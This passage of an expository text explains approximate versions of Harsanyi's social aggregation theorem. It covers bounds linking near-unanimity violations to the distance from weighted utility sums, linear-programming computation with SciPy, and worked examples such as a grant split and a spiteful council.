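The lotteries in any finite set S can be treated as prizes, and the planner still satisfies ε-Semistrong Pareto among their mixtures. The finite result therefore gives nonnegative weights for which the oscillation of e on these mixtures is at most ε. But a larger S may need different weights, and the proof needs a single list of weights that works for every lottery.

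A few fixed comparisons keep the weights from drifting away as S grows. In the council's case, suppose that every S includes the pool alone and building neither. Whatever else S contains, the swimmer's weight a1 must satisfy

0.6 − a1 = e(pool) − e(neither).

With ε = 0.05, the right-hand side lies between −0.05 and 0.05, so a1 lies between 0.55 and 0.65. Likewise, including the library alone as an option keeps the reader's weight between 0.25 and 0.35. The weights stay in these ranges even if the council adds a thousand more options, provided that no violation exceeds 0.05.

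Nascimento does the same for any finite society. For each independent group of n people, independence guarantees that there are n pairs of lotteries whose utility differences for the group form an invertible n-by-n matrix. If S contains these lotteries, each pair gives one linear equation for the group's weights:

the sum of the terms ai[ui(x) − ui(y)] = u0(x) − u0(y) − [e(x) − e(y)].

The last bracket is unknown but lies between −ε and ε. Inverting the matrix then gives a bound on the weights that depends on ε and the chosen pairs but not on the rest of S. A finite society has only finitely many independent groups, so one bound covers them all. An infinite society can have infinitely many, and there may be no single bound that covers them all.

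The proof now takes a limit. Every finite set S that includes the chosen lotteries has a list of weights in the same bounded box. Because the box is compact, it contains a list a such that every finite set of lotteries is contained in some finite S whose weights are as close to a as we like. Take any two lotteries x and y. For the weights of any such S that contains both, e(y) − e(x) is at most ε. This difference varies continuously with the weights, so it is also at most ε for a. Since x and y were arbitrary, the oscillation of e on the whole set of options is at most ε, and Proposition 1 gives the constant and the bound ε/2.

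The distance stays at or below ε/2 even when two people's utilities almost coincide, so a slight failure of unanimity does not have a large effect in that case. The matrix is then nearly singular, and the range for the weights may be very wide, but the proof uses the width of the range only to guarantee that a limit exists.

### An exact formula for the distance

Theorem 3 as stated gives an upper bound for a given ε. It also yields the exact distance. Let D be the least upper bound of the planner's violations:

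D = sup{u0(y) − u0(x) : ui(x) ≥ ui(y) for every individual i}.

Suppose that D is finite. By definition, the planner satisfies ε-Semistrong Pareto with ε = D, so by Theorem 3 some weighted sum with nonnegative weights is within D/2 of u0. No such sum can be closer. If one were within δ/2 for some δ smaller than D, then by the two-line argument no violation would exceed δ, and D would not be the least upper bound. The distance from u0 to the nearest such sum is therefore exactly D/2. If D is infinite, then by the same argument every such sum is infinitely far from u0.

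The duality formula thus holds for every convex set of options, with a supremum in place of the maximum. Nascimento proves it only for compact sets and continuous utilities, but suspects that it extends further and expects the proof to resemble that of Theorem 3. The extension follows directly from Theorem 3 itself.

Without compactness, though, there may be no worst pair. Suppose that a council has infinitely many designs for a town flag, that its utility for design n is 1 − 1/n, and that every resident is indifferent among them. Its violations come arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, so D = 1. The nearest weighted sum still exists and is the constant ½, at a distance of ½.

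The formula is an equality, so the factor of one half cannot be improved for any planner. It also contains no factor that grows with the number of people or prizes.

An obvious way of finding the weights lacks this independence from size. Suppose that each of ten residents wants a different building. The council has utility 0 for building nothing and 0.1 per building when it builds two or more. It dislikes serving only one resident, so it values any single building at 0.05. The largest violation occurs between one building drawn at random and a 10% chance of all ten. Both give every resident a 10% chance of getting the building they want, but the council values the first at 0.05 and the second at 0.1, a difference of 0.05. An analyst who takes the weights from the single-building prizes will give each resident 0.05 and predict a utility of 0.5 for all ten buildings, when the true figure is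 1. This error of 0.5 is ten times the largest violation, and with a hundred residents and the same council rule the error would be a hundred times the largest violation. Weights of 0.1 and a constant of −0.025 are never off by more than 0.025.

The number of people and prizes can still affect D. Adding a person makes unanimous agreement harder to reach, so fewer pairs count and D can only fall or stay the same. On the other side of the equation, the weighted sum gains a term, so it fits the planner's utility at least as well as before. Adding a prize has the opposite effect, since it creates new pairs of lotteries at which the planner may violate unanimity and adds a point that the weighted sum must match.

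### When only strict unanimity counts

Some planners may feel bound by unanimity only when everybody has a strict preference. In the exact theory, the condition is known as Weak Pareto: if every individual strictly prefers x to y, so does the planner. Weymark, in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and the Weak Pareto Principle*, examined its use in place of Pareto Indifference. The approximate counterpart is

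if ui(x) > ui(y) for every individual i, then u0(x) ≥ u0(y) − ε.

This condition applies to fewer pairs than ε-Semistrong Pareto, because a single indifferent person excludes a pair. It still gives the same bound of ε/2 if there are lotteries g and h such that everyone strictly prefers g to h. De Meyer and Mongin call this requirement minimum agreement.

To see why, take any x and y for which everyone finds x at least as good as y, possibly with some people indifferent. Mix a small share t of g into x, and the same share of h into y. For each individual, the first mixture exceeds the second by

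(1 − t)[ui(x) − ui(y)] + t[ui(g) − ui(h)],

which is strictly positive. The strict condition therefore applies to the two mixtures, and so

(1 − t)[u0(y) − u0(x)] + t[u0(h) − u0(g)] ≤ ε.

As t shrinks to zero, the second term vanishes, leaving u0(y) − u0(x) ≤ ε. The planner therefore satisfies ε-Semistrong Pareto, and Theorem 3 applies. The argument works however small each individual's gain from h to g is, and whether or not the planner shares the preference for g. De Meyer and Mongin mixed in an agreed pair in the same way to show that, under minimum agreement, the strict clause of Strong Pareto implies the whole condition. For Weak Pareto, they instead used a separation argument to show that Weak Pareto and minimum agreement together give nonnegative weights that are not all zero.

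Without minimum agreement, the strict condition never applies, so every planner satisfies it with ε = 0. This happens whenever one individual is indifferent between all options. In an example from De Meyer and Mongin, the options are the points s of a line, with u0 = s, u1 = −s and u2 = 0. Because the second individual is always indifferent, the planner can always oppose the first and still satisfy the condition. Since s is unbounded, the planner's utility is infinitely far from every weighted sum with nonnegative weights. The planner also satisfies Pareto Indifference exactly, with a weight of −1 on the first individual.

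In general, minimum agreement fails exactly when some nonnegative weights, not all zero, make the weighted sum of the individual utilities constant. If such weights exist, not everyone can gain at once, because that would increase the weighted sum. Conversely, if minimum agreement fails, the set of the individuals' utility differences contains no point at which everyone gains. A hyperplane then separates this set from the region where everyone gains, and its coefficients are the nonnegative weights. Swapping x and y shows, as before, that the weighted sum of the differences is zero for every pair.

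Dividing a fixed budget is a case of this kind. Suppose two residents share $1,000, each cares only about their own expected share, and the council must hand out the whole amount. Their expected shares always add up to $1,000, so no change can benefit both, and the strict condition holds with ε = 0. Suppose the council has utility 1 for an even split and 0 for giving everything to one resident. Both residents are indifferent between the even split and a fair coin toss for the whole sum, so the council's violation of ordinary unanimity is 1. The distance to the nearest weighted sum is at least ½. If the council may also leave money unspent, both residents strictly prefer $500 each to $250 each, so minimum agreement holds and the strict condition again gives the bound of ε/2.

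## Calculating the nearest weighted sum

When there are finitely many prizes, an analyst who knows everyone's utilities can calculate the distance by solving the linear programme used to prove the bound. The steps are as follows.

1. List the prizes, with the planner's utility and every individual's utility for each one.
2. Solve the linear programme. Choose nonnegative weights a1, ..., aN and two numbers M and m so that M − m is as small as possible, while e = u0 − a1u1 − ... − aNuN stays between m and M at every prize. For N individuals there are N + 2 variables, and each prize adds two constraints.
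3. Read off the weights and centre the residual with the constant b = (M + m)/2. The distance is (M − m)/2.
4. Read a worst pair of lotteries from the dual solution. The multipliers on the constraints e(k) ≤ M are the probabilities of the prizes in y, and the multipliers on m ≤ e(k) are their probabilities in x.
5. Check that everyone finds x at least as good as y, and that u0(y) − u0(x) equals M − m.

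The pair of lotteries is a certificate, so anyone can confirm the answer with a little arithmetic, without solving the programme again.

### Splitting a grant

Suppose a fund has one grant and two applicants, Ann and Ben. It can give the whole grant to Ann, the whole grant to Ben, nothing to either, or half to each. Each applicant's utility is the share they receive. The fund, as the planner, values a whole grant to either applicant at 0.5 and adds a bonus of 0.1 for the equal split out of a moral concern for equality.

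| Prize | Ann (u1) | Ben (u2) | Fund (u0) | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all to Ann | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 − a1 |
| B: all to Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 − a2 |
| C: nothing to either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: half to each | ½ | ½ | 0.6 | 0.6 − ½a1 − ½a2 |

The programme has four variables, a1, a2, M and m, and eight constraints, which keep the four entries in the last column between m and M. It is small enough to solve by hand. Compare e at D with the average of e at A and B:

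e(D) − ½e(A) − ½e(B) = 0.6 − ½a1 − ½a2 − ½(0.5 − a1) − ½(0.5 − a2) = 0.1.

The weights cancel, so e is always 0.1 higher at D than it is on average at A and B, and M − m cannot be less than 0.1. Weights of 0.55 each achieve this minimum. They make e equal to −0.05 at A and B, 0 at C and 0.05 at D, so M = 0.05, m = −0.05 and b = 0. The function 0.55u1 + 0.55u2 is therefore a nearest weighted sum, and its distance from the fund's utility is 0.05.

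The same calculation gives the certificate. Let y be the equal split D, and let x be a fair coin toss that gives the whole grant to Ann or to Ben. Both options give each applicant an expected share of one half, so both applicants are indifferent between them. The fund values the split at 0.6 and the coin toss at 0.5, so the violation is 0.1.

No other pair has a larger violation, because the fund's utility is always within 0.05 of a weighted sum with nonnegative weights.

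The fund's utility runs from 0 at C to 0.6 at D, so ε divided by the oscillation is 0.1/0.6, or one sixth. The distance is half of that, one twelfth of the range.

### The certificate as a picture

We can plot each prize as a point whose coordinates are Ann's and Ben's utilities, with the fund's utility as a height above that point. A weighted sum is then a flat surface, and we want the one closest to all the heights. The point for D lies halfway between those for A and B, but its height is 0.1 above the average of theirs. A flat surface's height at D must equal the average of its heights at A and B, so it can't match all three. The closest one passes 0.05 below D and 0.05 above A and B.

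This is a Chebyshev approximation problem, which means fitting a function with a combination of given functions so that the largest error is as small as possible. *Optimality Conditions for Multivariate Chebyshev Approximation* (Goldsztejn, 2023) surveys tests for whether a fit is the best one. For flat surfaces, the test uses the set of points where the error is largest in one direction and the set where it is largest in the other. The fit is best exactly when the convex hulls of these sets (the smallest convex sets containing them) intersect. For the fund, the point D lies on the segment between A and B.

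A related test, due to Theodore Rivlin and Harold Shapiro, gives each point of largest error a number that is either zero or has the same sign as the error. The fit is best if and only if one can choose these numbers, not all zero, so that multiplying them by the values of each given function and adding the results gives zero. For the fund, the numbers are 1 at D and −½ at each of A and B. Because the constant function is one of the given functions, the numbers add up to zero, and the absolute values of the positive and negative ones can be rescaled to give the probabilities of lotteries y and x respectively. These tests allow weights of any sign. If weights must be nonnegative, someone with weight zero may strictly prefer x, so the two lotteries need not have equal utility for everyone.

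### Solving the programme by computer

Standard software solves the programme, but the default bounds on its variables may need changing. SciPy's *linprog(method=’highs’)*, a function in a free Python library, keeps every variable at zero or above unless the user changes the bounds. This suits the weights, but M and m must be free to take negative values. For example, when the town council that values both its pool and its library at 1 builds neither, its e is zero, so the default bounds force m to be zero. The weights then cannot exceed 0.6 and 0.3, which leaves e at 0.1 or more when the council builds both. The function would report a largest violation of 0.1 when the true figure is 0.05.

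The function returns the dual multipliers as "marginals". Each marginal is the rate at which the minimum changes as the right-hand side of a constraint increases. When every constraint is written as "at most", increasing the right-hand side loosens the constraint, which cannot raise the minimum, so the marginals are zero or negative. Reversing their signs gives the probabilities. For the fund, the marginals are −1 for the upper constraint at D and −½ for each of the lower constraints at A and B.

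The multipliers also show how the answer depends on the data. As long as the same pair remains the worst, raising the fund's utility of D by 0.01 increases the largest violation by 0.01. Raising its utility of A by 0.01 reduces the violation by 0.005, because A has a probability of one half in the coin toss.

Textbooks often set up the programme a little differently. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe minimise a number t that limits the size of every error. This version again has N + 2 variables, counting the constant b, and two constraints per prize, but t is the distance itself. The multipliers for each lottery then add up to one half, so the analyst must double them.

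Software also rounds, and by default SciPy lets a solution miss a constraint by up to one ten-millionth. It is therefore sensible to scale the planner's utility to run from 0 to 1 before starting, and not to treat a reported violation of one hundred-millionth as a breach of unanimity. Rounding can also leave someone slightly worse off under x than under y, so that the pair is not yet a valid certificate. Replacing the decimals with nearby simple fractions, such as ½ for 0.4999999, often fixes this.

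### Why sure prizes are not enough

The four prizes form six pairs, and the fund respects unanimity in all of them. Ann and Ben disagree about A and B, A and D, and B and D, so the unanimity condition doesn't apply to those pairs. The other three pairs compare C with A, B or D, and neither the applicants nor the fund prefer C in any of them. An analyst who asked the fund only about sure prizes would conclude that ε is zero, because the violation appears only in the comparison between the equal split and the coin toss.

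Adding fair coin tosses to the questions doesn't always help. Suppose the fund's favourite split gave Ann 30% and Ben 70%, and the fund's utility for it was still 0.6. No comparison among sure prizes and fair coin tosses between two prizes would then reveal a violation. Yet both applicants would be indifferent between this split and a lottery that gave the whole grant to Ann with probability 0.3 and to Ben with probability 0.7, while the fund would prefer the split by 0.1.

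The linear programme covers all probabilities at once, so the analyst does not have to guess which lotteries to try. The dual has one constraint for each of the N + 2 variables, and such a programme always has an optimal solution with at most N + 2 nonzero multipliers, so some worst pair of lotteries involves at most N + 2 prizes between them. With two applicants, the pair needs at most four prizes, even if the fund has a thousand ways of dividing the grant.

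### Many weights can be equally good

Weights of 0.55 are not the only best choice for the fund. Any equal weights from 0.5 to 0.6 achieve the same distance of 0.05. To see why, write the weighted sum with weights a and its best constant as

0.55 + a(u1 + u2 − 1).

The bracket is zero at A, B and D, since the applicants' shares add up to one at each. The sum is therefore 0.55 at these three prizes for every a, and the errors there stay at 0.05. Only the value at C changes with a. It is 0.55 − a, while the fund's utility is 0, so the error at C stays within 0.05 as long as a lies between 0.5 and 0.6. Unequal weights are never optimal, because M − m can equal 0.1 only if e takes the same lowest value at A and B.

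The small distance thus shows that the fund gives the applicants equal weight, but it doesn't determine how much a whole grant adds to the fund's utility. Many solvers stop at a corner of the set of optimal solutions, so they would report only 0.5 or only 0.6, although the values between are also optimal. To find the full range, the analyst can fix M − m at its minimum, then minimise and maximise each weight in turn.

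In approximation theory, a family of n independent functions gives a unique best fit to every target only if it meets the Haar condition. As Goldsztejn explains, this condition requires that every nonzero combination of the functions vanish at no more than n − 1 points. The fund's family consists of u1, u2 and a constant, so n is 3. The combination u1 + u2 − 1 vanishes at three prizes, so the family fails the condition.

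Roshchina, Sukhorukova and Ugon (2019), in *Uniqueness of solutions in multivariate Chebyshev approximation problems*, proved that when there are several best fits, they all share a core set of points with the largest error. Here the core is A, B and D. C also has the largest error only at the two ends of the range, where a is 0.5 or 0.6. They also proved that in such cases some nonzero combination of the functions vanishes at every point in the core, as u1 + u2 − 1 does here.

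A tiny change in the prizes can make the optimal weights unique without making them reliable. Suppose the paperwork for splitting the grant means that D leaves each applicant with 0.499. The only optimal weights are then 0.5 each, and the distance is 0.0505. If a small donation instead raises each half to 0.501, the only optimal weights are about 0.599 each, and the distance is 0.0494. The weights differ by almost a fifth between the two cases, while the distances differ by about 0.001.

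In both versions, however, all equal weights from 0.5 to 0.599 give a distance within about 0.0001 of the minimum. Reporting the range of nearly optimal weights is therefore more informative than reporting the single list a computer returns.

### When two people have nearly the same tastes

Weights can also be unstable because individual utilities are nearly dependent. Suppose a planner chooses between a concert, a film and nothing for Carol and Dan. Both have utility 1 for the concert and 0 for nothing. The film is worth 0 to Carol and 0.01 to Dan. The planner values the concert at 1, the film at 0.005 and nothing at 0, so weights of one half each fit exactly.

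If the planner's utility of the film falls to 0, the exact weights become 1 for Carol and 0 for Dan. If it rises to 0.01, they become 0 for Carol and 1 for Dan. A change of 0.005 in one number transfers all of one person's weight to the other, although the distance is zero in all three cases.

The matrix in Nascimento's proof for general sets of options shows how large such effects can be. Its rows hold the utility differences of the group for chosen pairs of lotteries. For Carol and Dan, take the concert against nothing and the film against nothing:

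a1 + a2 = 1 − [e(concert) − e(nothing)],

0.01a2 = 0.005 − [e(film) − e(nothing)].

Under ε-Semistrong Pareto, the best weights keep each bracket between −ε and ε. Dividing the second equation by 0.01 shows that Dan's weight lies within 100ε of one half. If ε is 0.005, his weight could be anything from 0 to 1.

For a larger group, the analyst inverts the matrix and adds up the absolute values in each row of the inverse. The corresponding weight can differ from its value with all brackets at zero by at most this total times ε. Carol's total is 101 and Dan's is 100. Their combined weight stays within ε of 1 by the first equation, so the data determine how much the planner cares about the pair but leave the split between them largely undetermined.

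The distance does not depend on this division. If the planner's utility changes by at most δ at every prize, the weighted sum that was nearest is now at most δ further away, so the distance can rise by at most δ. Swapping the old and new utilities shows that it can also fall by at most δ. The largest violation, which is twice the distance, changes by at most 2δ.

If each individual's utility changes by at most δ and the weights stay fixed, the weighted sum changes by at most δ times the total weight, so errors in the utilities matter more when the weights are large. Boyd and Vandenberghe note that a good fit with small coefficients is less sensitive to such errors, and describe the common remedy of adding a penalty for large coefficients to the quantity to be minimised. The drawback in Harsanyi's setting is that a penalty on weights, unlike the least distance, depends on how the analyst scales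 each person's utility.

### Least squares and other measures of error

Many analysts would fit the weights by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors at the prizes. Its main attraction is that the nearest weighted sum is unique. *Some Applications of the Hahn-Banach Separation Theorem* (2017) restates Frigyes Riesz's theorem that, in a space with ordinary Euclidean distance or its infinite-dimensional counterpart, every closed convex set has exactly one point nearest to a given point. For finitely many prizes, the weighted sums with nonnegative weights form such a set.

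The maximum norm lacks this property because it is not strictly convex. A norm is strictly convex if the surface of its unit ball contains no straight segments. The unit ball of the maximum norm is a cube, and its flat faces allow several weighted sums to be equally near. *Some approximation problems in semi-algebraic geometry* (2014) states that the norms that add up the pth powers of the errors are strictly convex exactly when p lies strictly between 1 and infinity, which includes least squares (p = 2).

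A unique weighted sum can have more than one set of weights, since shifting weight between people with identical tastes can leave the sum unchanged. Nascimento suggests that, when the weights may have any sign, the Euclidean norm makes them unique under Independent Prospects, the condition that rules out such shifts.

The fund's utility gives different results under three measures of error. The errors in the table are the fund's utility minus the weighted sum.

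| Quantity to minimise | Weight on each applicant | Error at A and B | Error at C | Error at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | any a from 0.5 to 0.6 | −0.05 | a − 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Sum of squared errors | 0.533 | −0.033 | 0 | 0.067 |
| Sum of absolute errors | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Least squares gives a single answer, but its largest error is 0.067 instead of 0.05. Doubling that error gives an upper limit of 0.133 on the largest violation, which is actually 0.1. Minimising the sum of absolute errors puts the whole discrepancy at D and so recovers the fund's bonus for equality.

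Each measure has its own duality formula, and comparing them shows why the exact link to ε belongs to the maximum norm. If the planner violates unanimity at all, the distance under any norm is the largest value of

[u0(y) − u0(x)] / (length of y − x)

over pairs for which everyone finds x at least as good as y. The length is that of the list of probability differences, measured in the dual norm. For the maximum norm, the dual norm adds up the absolute differences. That total is 2 whenever x and y have no prize in common, which gives the familiar factor of one half.

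The Euclidean norm is its own dual, so under least squares the length varies from pair to pair. For the split and the coin toss, the length is the square root of 1 + ¼ + ¼, or about 1.22. The Euclidean distance is therefore 0.1/1.22, or about 0.082. In other examples, a smaller violation between two lotteries that spread their probability over many prizes can count for more than a larger one between two sure prizes.

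The least-squares weights also depend on how the analyst lists the prizes. Suppose the fund can pay the two halves by cheque or bank transfer, and nobody cares which. Listing these as separate prizes counts the error at D twice and raises the weights from 0.533 to 0.55. Duplicates don't change the largest error, which is the same over all lotteries as over the prizes alone.

Least squares does not make the weights of Carol and Dan more stable either. An exact fit has zero error under any norm, so the same change of 0.005 moves the weights just as far.

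An analyst who needs a single weighted sum can first minimise the largest error and then, if several sums achieve that minimum, choose the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. For the fund, this gives 0.55u1 + 0.55u2, which has no error at C. The second step breaks ties but cannot prevent the jump between shares of 0.499 and 0.501, because only one sum minimises the largest error at each of those shares.

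## When only shared indifference is respected

Some planners pay attention to unanimity only when every individual is indifferent between two lotteries. Harsanyi started from this condition. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, his 1955 paper used the indifference version of the Pareto principle and suggested a strong version in a footnote. Nascimento relaxes Harsanyi's condition to ε-Pareto Indifference, which requires, for all lotteries x and y:

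if ui(x) = ui(y) for every individual i, then |u0(x) − u0(y)| ≤ ε.

Nascimento's definition limits the difference in one direction only, but swapping x and y gives the other.

ε-Pareto Indifference applies to fewer pairs than ε-Semistrong Pareto, so any planner who satisfies the stronger condition also satisfies the weaker one with the same ε. It also requires less information, because the analyst has to know only when each person is indifferent, not which option they prefer otherwise. Replacing someone's utility ui with −ui therefore does not change the condition, so it cannot determine the sign of anyone's weight.

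### Adding each person's opposite

Nascimento's Theorem 4 states that ε-Pareto Indifference holds if and only if some weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with weights of any sign, is within ε/2 of u0 at every lottery. This follows from applying the theorem for nonnegative weights to a society of 2N people, formed by adding an imaginary person with utility −ui for each of the N individuals with utility ui.

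If a person and their opposite both find x at least as good as y, then ui(x) ≥ ui(y) and −ui(x) ≥ −ui(y), so ui(x) = ui(y). The enlarged society is therefore unanimous about x and y exactly when every original individual is indifferent between them, and ε-Semistrong Pareto for the 2N people is the same condition as ε-Pareto Indifference for the original N.

The theorem for nonnegative weights now gives each person a weight ci and their opposite a weight di, neither of them negative. Together they contribute

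ciui + di(−ui) = (ci − di)ui

to the weighted sum. The net weight ai = ci − di can have either sign, and every real number is a difference of this kind. This proves both directions of Theorem 4.

The device would fail for a condition that applies only when everyone strictly gains. A person and their opposite can never both gain, so the condition would never apply to the enlarged society.

There is also a direct geometric proof. Let the planner's utility of each lottery be a height above the lottery's utility profile. A profile may have several heights, but under ε-Pareto Indifference they differ by at most ε. Let top(P) be the least upper bound of the heights above a profile P, and bottom(P) their greatest lower bound. Since all the utilities preserve mixtures, top is concave and bottom is convex. Lowering top by ε/2 and raising bottom by ε/2 leaves top nowhere above bottom, so a flat surface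 fits between them. This surface is the graph of a weighted sum, and it passes within ε/2 of every height. The argument allows the surface to slope in any direction, so the weights can have any sign.

As with nonnegative weights, the distance is exactly half the largest violation. Here a violation is the difference in the planner's utility between two lotteries when every individual is indifferent between them.

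### A planner who counts a gain as a loss

Suppose the town with the swimmer and the reader can afford only one building. A new council favours the swimmer and resents the reader, so its utility is u0 = u1 − 0.2u2. As before, e is what remains of the council's utility after subtracting the residents' weighted utilities.

| Prize | Swimmer (u1) | Reader (u2) | Council (u0) | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
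| Pool | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − a1 |
| Library | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 − a2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the weights may have any sign, 1 and −0.2 fit exactly, and the distance is zero.

If the weights must be nonnegative, e is at most −0.2 for the library and always 0 for neither, so its oscillation is at least 0.2. A weight of 1 on the swimmer and 0 on the reader achieves this minimum. Adding the best constant gives u1 − 0.1, which differs from the council's utility by 0.1 at every prize, so the distance is 0.1.

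The negative weight shows up when the council compares two sure prizes, the library (x) and neither building (y). The swimmer is indifferent between them and the reader prefers x, but the council prefers y by 0.2. This violates Semistrong Pareto. Pareto Indifference does not apply to the pair because the reader is not indifferent.

The council could be much more hostile without violating Pareto Indifference. With u0 = u1 − ku2, for any positive k, the distance is still zero when the weights may have either sign, while the largest violation of Semistrong Pareto is k. The council's utility runs from −k to 1, so the violation is k/(1 + k) of its range. This fraction is 90% when k is 9 and approaches 100% as k grows. A small ε in ε-Pareto Indifference therefore puts no useful limit on how badly a planner may treat someone. D'Aspremont and Mongin list this among the objections to Harsanyi's theorem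 as a foundation for utilitarianism, since a person's welfare might count for nothing or even count against the total.

In this three-prize example, the zero distance with free signs is also uninformative about the council. The residents' expected utilities are the probabilities of a pool and of a library, which determine the whole lottery. No two different lotteries leave both residents indifferent, so every planner satisfies Pareto Indifference, even one that cares only about the town's reputation. More generally, Peitler and Schlag note that if individual preferences are diverse enough, a linear combination of the individuals' utilities can represent any expected-utility preference.

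If the town can also build both buildings, Pareto Indifference again constrains the council. Both residents are then indifferent between the either-or toss and the all-or-nothing toss, so the council must be too, which requires it to value having both buildings at exactly 0.8.

### Two people with opposed preferences

Nascimento's Example 5 adapts a case from Weymark's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). There are three prizes and two people who want opposite things. Suppose Erin wants a bus stop at the north end of a street and Frank wants it at the south end. A southern stop can be grey or green, which matters to the planner but not to Erin or Frank. The planner values the grey southern stop at some number α, where 0 ≤ α < 1.

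| Prize | Erin (u1) | Frank (u2) | Planner (u0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| South, grey | 0 | 1 | α |
| South, green | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each resident values the two southern stops equally, so any weighted sum of the residents' utilities has the same value at both. The planner's utilities for these stops differ by 1 − α, so e also differs by 1 − α between them. The oscillation of e is therefore at least 1 − α for any choice of weights.

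Nascimento achieves this minimum by giving Frank a weight of α and Erin a weight of 0. Then e is 0 for the northern stop and the grey southern one, and 1 − α for the green one, so the distance is (1 − α)/2. If α is 0.9, the planner cares mostly about the location, and the distance is 0.05.

When α is 0, Weymark's original case, the least oscillation is 1. This is also the oscillation of the planner's own utility, so no weighted sum approximates it better than the constant ½, which ignores both residents. Giving Frank more weight doesn't help, because it raises the value of both southern stops equally, while the planner assigns 1 to one of them and 0 to the other. ε-Pareto Indifference then fails for every ε below 1 and holds trivially at ε = 1.

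The distance in this example is the same whether or not the weights may be negative. Erin and Frank can both find x at least as good as y only if both are indifferent, so ε-Semistrong Pareto and ε-Pareto Indifference apply to the same pairs. Frank already has the preferences of Erin's imaginary opposite, so a negative weight on Erin has the same effect, up to a constant, as a positive weight on Frank.

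A negative weight therefore doesn't prove that the planner is hostile to the person who receives it. If the planner stops caring about colour, so that α is 1, the planner's utility is the same as Frank's, but a program that allows negative weights might return −1 on Erin instead of 1 on Frank. In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) note that without Independent Prospects the weights need not all be positive, even if the planner satisfies Strong Pareto.

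### Comparing the two distances

A more reliable test of hostility is to calculate the distance both with nonnegative weights and with weights of any sign. The second calculation uses the same linear programme without the constraints ai ≥ 0. In SciPy, the weights then need the same free bounds as M and m.

Allowing negative weights cannot worsen the fit, and the amount by which it reduces the distance measures how much of the failure comes from counting someone's gain as a loss. The remaining distance comes from concerns that no weights on the residents' utilities can capture, such as the colour of a bus stop or whether two people win together.

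The table below compares four councils in the town with the swimmer and the reader, where building both the pool and the library is again an option.

| Council | Neither | Pool | Library | Both | Distance, any signs | Distance, nonnegative weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
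| 4 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

Council 1 wants the residents to win or lose together. Its best weights, 0.65 and 0.35, are both positive, so allowing negative weights cannot improve the fit. Council 2 has the spiteful utility u1 − 0.2u2, and its distance falls from 0.1 to zero when the reader's weight is allowed to be negative.

Council 3 combines the two motives. It values having both buildings 0.1 more than the spiteful formula would, which creates a violation of 0.05 between the two coin tosses. If the weights can have either sign, the best ones are 1.05 and −0.15, and the distance is 0.025. If the weights must be nonnegative, the worst pair is the library against neither building, and the distance is 0.1. The restriction on signs therefore accounts for three quarters of that 0.1.

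A larger violation can hide a smaller one from this method, because each distance depends only on the largest violation of its kind. Council 4 is an example. It prefers building nothing to building the library alone, by 0.1, so in that comparison it counts the reader's gain as a loss. But it also strongly favours having both buildings, which creates a larger violation of 0.3 between the coin tosses. The best weights are 1.3 and 0.2, and the gap is zero. An analyst worried about one resident can check for this directly by finding the largest violation among pairs where that resident prefers x and everyone else is indifferent.

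Solving one of the two programmes is often enough. If the best nonnegative weights are all positive, everyone is indifferent in the worst pair, as the proof of the bound showed, so the gap is zero. For example, the fund that adds a bonus for splitting its grant equally has positive best weights on both Ann and Ben, and its concern for equality does not involve counting either applicant's gain as a loss. The gap is also zero if the programme with free signs returns no negative weight.

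When some weights are negative, they give an upper limit on the gap. Take the best weighted sum with free signs, and replace each term that has a negative weight with a constant at the midpoint of that term's range. This changes the sum by at most half the size of the weight times the oscillation of the person's utility, for each such person. The resulting sum has only nonnegative weights, so

gap ≤ ½ × total of |ai| × (oscillation of ui), over everyone with a negative weight.

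For Council 3, the limit is ½ × 0.15 × 1 = 0.075, which equals the gap. For the planner who shares Frank's utility, a list with a weight of −1 on Erin gives a limit of ½, although the gap is zero. The limit can be this loose when a positive weight on another person can replace the negative one.

In a larger group, the analyst may also want to know whose gains the planner counts as losses. The first people to check are those who strictly prefer x in the worst pair for nonnegative weights. In Council 2, that is the reader. The analyst can then allow one person at a time to have a negative weight and see how much the distance falls.

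These reductions do not always add up to the gap. Suppose a second reader with identical tastes moves to Council 2's town and the council's utility stays the same. A negative weight on either reader alone then reduces the distance from 0.1 to zero, so the two reductions total 0.2, twice the gap. We can tell from the data that the council counts a gain for readers as a loss, but not which reader's gain it counts that way.

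## Requiring a positive weight for every person

Nonnegative weights can be zero, so a weighted sum can be as close to the planner's utility as the bound guarantees and still ignore someone. For the spiteful council with utility u1 − 0.2u2, for example, the weighted sum gives the reader a weight of 0. In the exact theory, Strong Pareto rules this out.

Nascimento first considers a direct relaxation of Strong Pareto. A planner satisfies ε-Strong Pareto if, for all lotteries x and y such that every individual finds x at least as good as y,

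u0(x) ≥ u0(y) − ε, and

u0(x) > u0(y) − ε if some individual strictly prefers x.

The first line is ε-Semistrong Pareto, and the second is a strict clause that gives individual gains some force.

The strict clause matters only when ε equals D, where D is again the least upper bound of the planner's violations. It then requires that nobody strictly prefers x in any pair whose violation equals D. If ε is larger than D, every violation is below ε, so the strict inequality holds automatically. If ε is smaller than D, the first line already fails.

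For the spiteful council, D is 0.2 and the reader strictly prefers x in the worst pair, so ε-Strong Pareto fails at ε = 0.2 and holds at every higher value. Positive weights are likewise impossible at ε = 0.2 and possible at every higher value. A weight of a2 on the reader makes the oscillation of the residual at least 0.2 + a2, so a2 cannot be positive at ε = 0.2, but it can be 0.01 at ε = 0.21.

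### A curved set of options

ε-Strong Pareto does not always guarantee positive weights, as Nascimento's Example 6 shows. The options are the points (x1, x2) of a quarter disc, with x1 and x2 at least zero and x1² + x2² at most 1. There is one individual, with u1 = x2, and the planner has u0 = −x1. We can think of x1 as a cost that only the planner minds and x2 as a benefit that only the individual wants. Let ε = 1.

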